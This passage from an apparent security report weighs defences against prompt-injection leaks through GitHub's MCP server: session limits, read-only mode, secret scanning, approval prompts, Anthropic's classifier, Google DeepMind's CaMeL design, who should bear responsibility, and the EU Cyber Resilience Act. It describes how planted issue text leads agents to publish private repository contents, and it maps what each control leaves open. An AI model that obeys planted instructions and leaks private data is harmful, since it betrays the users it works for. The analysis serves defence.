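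Invariant Labs published a session limit, a rule that blocks a call if it names a different repository from an earlier call in the same session. In the GitHub leak, this rule would have let the agent read the public issues but not open the private file. The user could still work on the private project in another session with the same token. Invariant Labs doesn't report how often real tasks need two repositories at once, so it's unclear how often the rule would block legitimate work. The rule might also let the agent list the user's repositories, and that list can be private. The text leaked in the demonstration included the name of a private project.

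A client could build this rule in. GitHub could probably enforce something similar in its server, which receives calls to its tools in order, though not the conversation. GitHub already confines its Copilot coding agent to one repository. For Agentic Workflows, Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* recommends a setting that lets the agent read only the current repository, which would have stopped GitLost.

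### Stopping publication

In read-only mode, the agent can read issues, pull requests and code, but GitHub says it "can't push changes". This stops the agent from sending data out through GitHub's server, although it could still do so through another tool in the same session. The user would have to post any reply or fix themselves.

Customers can also choose individual tools. A developer who enables only the tools for reading files and pull requests gets an agent that can't write to GitHub. GitHub promotes this mainly as a way to save space in the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once, since tool descriptions take up part of it. Loading three to ten of the most used tools instead of the default set takes up roughly 60–90% less space, so customers who need only a few tools have a reason to remove the rest even if they aren't worried about security.

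GitHub's scan for secrets interferes less with the agent's work. GitHub says the scan is on by default for public repositories and for private ones covered by its Advanced Security product, and that users can override a block. The scan would not have stopped the Invariant attack, which leaked a salary and a plan to move abroad. GitHub acknowledges that the scan doesn't catch such private data or cover every channel.

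In Agentic Workflows, GitHub goes further and holds the agent's output until other software has vetted it. GitHub says these checks limit the type and number of writes and remove secrets. GitLost still worked because it needed only one comment, which the workflow was allowed to post. A filter that looks for keys or spam treats a paragraph from a private README as ordinary text.

### What people do with approval prompts

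The client could have asked the user before each of these calls. The best evidence on whether that works is Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But when Anthropic showed dangerous commands to paid testers, they refused only 13.6%, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed. They also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

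Anthropic published these results to justify a change in its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own code, where they might have been more careful. Still, the results are consistent with users' settings, since a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. The study covers only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how often review succeeds. Supabase recommends keeping manual approval on, but warns that users will tire of it.

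Vendors can ask users for permission less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that running commands in a sandbox, which limits what they can access, cut permission prompts by 84%. Sandboxing wouldn't help much with the GitHub leak, because the agent sent the data through a server that the user had deliberately connected.

A check on the destination would help more. Anthropic's classifier now checks whether a push or pull request has a public, private or trusted destination, and is meant to flag private code being sent to a public repository. The Invariant attack leaked data through such a pull request. Anthropic hasn't published a success rate for this check alone. In tests by Apollo Research, a safety company, the whole classifier missed 12% of a set of synthetic attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward.

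People also seem to pay more attention to bigger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections may have nothing to do with security, though. Approving a plan protects the user only if the agent has to stick to it after reading a stranger's text.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, makes the agent stick to its plan. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it grew out of the "dual LLM" pattern that Willison had proposed two years earlier. Suppose a maintainer asks for a summary of the open issues, posted on the project's public page:

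1. A privileged model reads the maintainer's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the issues. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the issues, has them summarized and posts the result.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the issues in a variable that the privileged model never reads.
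3. The interpreter gives the issues to a quarantined model, which writes the summary. This model has no tools, so an instruction hidden in an issue can't make it do anything except return a bad summary.
4. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to each value. They record where the value came from and who may read it, and the interpreter tracks which values were derived from which others.
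5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. A policy could forbid posting text from a private repository on a public page, for example.

A planted issue can't add a step that opens a private file, because the privileged model finished the program before anything read the issue. The last two steps deal with a weakness in Willison's original pattern. If a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in some notes and send him a document, an attacker who can edit the notes can substitute another address. The plan stays the same, but the document goes to the wrong person. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from an untrusted source, so it can refuse to send the document or ask the user first.

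*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others, using 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. All the attacks that still succeeded relied on one agent passing a stranger's text to another as part of its instructions. When agents had to send such text through a separate channel, no attack succeeded.

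Two older models account for most of the improvement. Without a defense, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. CaMeL could therefore lower the success rate only slightly for the strongest models on this benchmark, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that better attacks might succeed. They ran CaMeL without security policies, so their results show how well it protects the plan but not how well it controls where private data goes.

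CaMeL makes agents less capable. On a separate set of industrial tasks, it lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Two other evaluations found a much larger loss. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, and *AgentSys* (2026) reports a success rate of about 30% on ordinary tasks. CaMeL is also slow and expensive. *ToolFence* (2026) measured an average of 81.7 seconds per task, against 6.3 with no defense, and *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task used almost three times as much text. These four papers propose rival defenses, and their researchers may have spent less effort tuning CaMeL than tuning their own.

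The GitHub leak began with a request that CaMeL handles poorly. The owner asked the agent to look at the open issues and address them, and nobody can plan how to address an issue without reading it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a basic limit of such designs, which struggle when the untrusted text determines what has to be done. The paper adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen by having the planner write out many possible branches in advance. This version kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still fool it into taking a branch the planner had meant for another situation, for instance with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice.

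Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies, which makes Willison nervous after two decades of working on application security. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) add in *CaMeLoT* that a CaMeL policy applies to one tool call at a time, so it can't naturally express a rule about the whole task, such as that the agent must resolve every security incident it opens before it finishes. Their extension checks the plan against such rules before the agent runs it.

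A client's maker would have to build most of CaMeL, but an integration's vendor could make it work better. The planner needs the format of a tool's results in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add it to every tool description in their benchmarks. GitHub also knows which repositories are private and could label their contents. GitHub Next describes such labels in Agentic Workflows, and a rule that an agent holding private data may write only to places cleared for that data. When GitHub Next wrote this, the software tracked the labels but didn't enforce the rule. The code change of July 2026 suggests that GitHub has since begun enforcing it.

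### What each control leaves open

The table applies these controls to the GitHub leak.

| Party | Control | What it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | Lockdown mode | Text by people without push access to a public repository | Text in private repositories, and any job that needs outsiders' issues |
| Integration | Secret scanning | Recognizable keys and other credentials | Salaries, plans, names and most private text |
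| Integration | Read-only mode | Writing through that server | Exits through other tools |
| Client | Human approval | Calls that the user refuses | Calls approved out of habit |
| Client | One repository per session | Moving files' contents from one repository to another | Leaks within a repository or through another service |
| Client | CaMeL | New steps added by a stranger's text and, with suitable policies, forbidden movements of data | False values, wrong branches, and tasks that can't be planned in advance |
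| User | Narrow token | Access to repositories the user didn't choose | Anything private that the token still covers |

Unlike the other safeguards, read-only mode and a narrow token work even if the agent is completely misled and nobody is watching. They are also simple to test. But customers have to know they need them, and neither helps much with a task that involves reading private files and replying in public.

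### Responsibility and the cost of prevention

One common principle assigns responsibility to the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, which legal scholars call the "cheapest cost avoider". The principle is practical because blaming a party that can't stop a leak won't prevent the next one.

GitHub can change a default once, whereas every user has to narrow their own token, and most would first have to learn about the risk. The principle seems to favor GitHub when only one user is considered, because narrowing a token takes a few minutes. But if 10,000 users each spent 15 minutes on it, that would be 2,500 hours of work. A stricter default would also create work for maintainers who want help with the public's issues, because they would have to turn it off. Neither GitHub nor Invariant Labs has published figures that show which burden is greater.

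It is clearer who can best stop some other leaks. Salesforce could block images from unknown websites for all its customers at once. Few customers would miss the images, and none could have blocked them as easily as Salesforce.

The principle works less well when several parties each control part of the fix, as with GitHub's server. GitHub knows that a file is private and that a page is public, the client has the user's request, and the user knows whether the file matters. A good check on publication would need at least GitHub's information and the client's. GitHub could label a result as private, and the client could block labeled text from public pull requests. The label is useless unless clients act on it, and without it they can't easily tell which text to block. If GitHub bore all the responsibility, client makers would have little reason to build their part.

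Which party can stop the leak most easily also depends on what the others have already done. A user with a narrow token gains little from lockdown mode, and a broad token is less dangerous when lockdown mode is on. Each party can therefore treat the other's control as a reason not to provide its own, as happened between Sentry and Cursor with different controls. It makes more sense to apply the principle to one control at a time. Only GitHub can set its server's defaults, only the client's maker can decide what an approval prompt shows, and only the user can decide which repositories to connect. Each party can then be found to have failed at its own part, whether or not the others did theirs.

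### The Cyber Resilience Act

European Union law has begun to assign some of these duties to manufacturers. *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. It defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit, according to the text on Springlex, a website that republishes EU law. The broad word "susceptibility" seems a good description of a client that follows strangers' instructions. It fits GitHub's server less well, because GitHub can say that only the agent was susceptible. As with CVEs, someone still has to decide which product has the weakness.

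Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* sets out the deadlines. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the vulnerability or incident, and a fuller report within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or a month after the second report for a severe incident.

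The leaks that researchers demonstrated on their own accounts would not have triggered these duties. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it, according to a related regulation that Springlex also reproduces. Such evidence may be hard to find, since a misled agent's calls can look like normal work. The reporting deadline also starts to run only when the manufacturer is aware of the problem, which according to cyberresilienceact.eu means having reached "a reasonable degree of certainty" after an initial assessment. A vendor that has classified a leak as expected behavior might argue that it never became aware of a vulnerability. That argument would be harder to make about a severe incident, a category that NCSC Ireland describes as covering security incidents that affect, or could affect, the confidentiality of data.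 A real theft might therefore have to be reported even if the vendor denied that its product had a flaw.

Many hosted integrations are probably outside the Act. Under the European Commission's July 2026 guidance, which Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* summarizes, the Act covers software that a customer installs, but not software that the customer only accesses remotely, unless it supports a covered product. On this reading, the Act covers Cursor and Salesforce's Agentforce Vibes extension, but probably not Rovo or Agentforce in a web browser. The guidance isn't binding, as Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes, so a court could decide otherwise. A separate directive on the security of organizations applies to cloud providers above a certain size.

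The exception could produce odd results for MCP servers. It covers a remote service when the product's maker developed the service, or had it developed, and the product needs it for one of its functions. The exception might therefore cover GitHub's hosted server when it supports GitHub's own Copilot extension, but not when a customer connects the same server to Cursor, because Cursor's maker had no part in developing it.

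The Act applies only to software supplied commercially, and GitHub, Supabase and Sentry give away their downloadable servers as open source. According to Orrick, free software can still count as commercially supplied if it helps its maker earn money from other products or services. A free server that connects agents to a paid service could well meet that test, although the guidance, as the two law firms describe it, doesn't mention MCP servers.

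The Act's main security requirements apply from 11 December 2027. According to Addleshaw Goddard, manufacturers will have to assess a product's risks in light of its intended purpose and its "reasonably foreseeable use". Orrick adds that they can't set the acceptable level of risk to suit their commercial strategy. If the Act covers the downloadable version of Supabase's server, the company could not rely only on its statement that the server is for development and testing, because it has acknowledged that some customers build on production databases.
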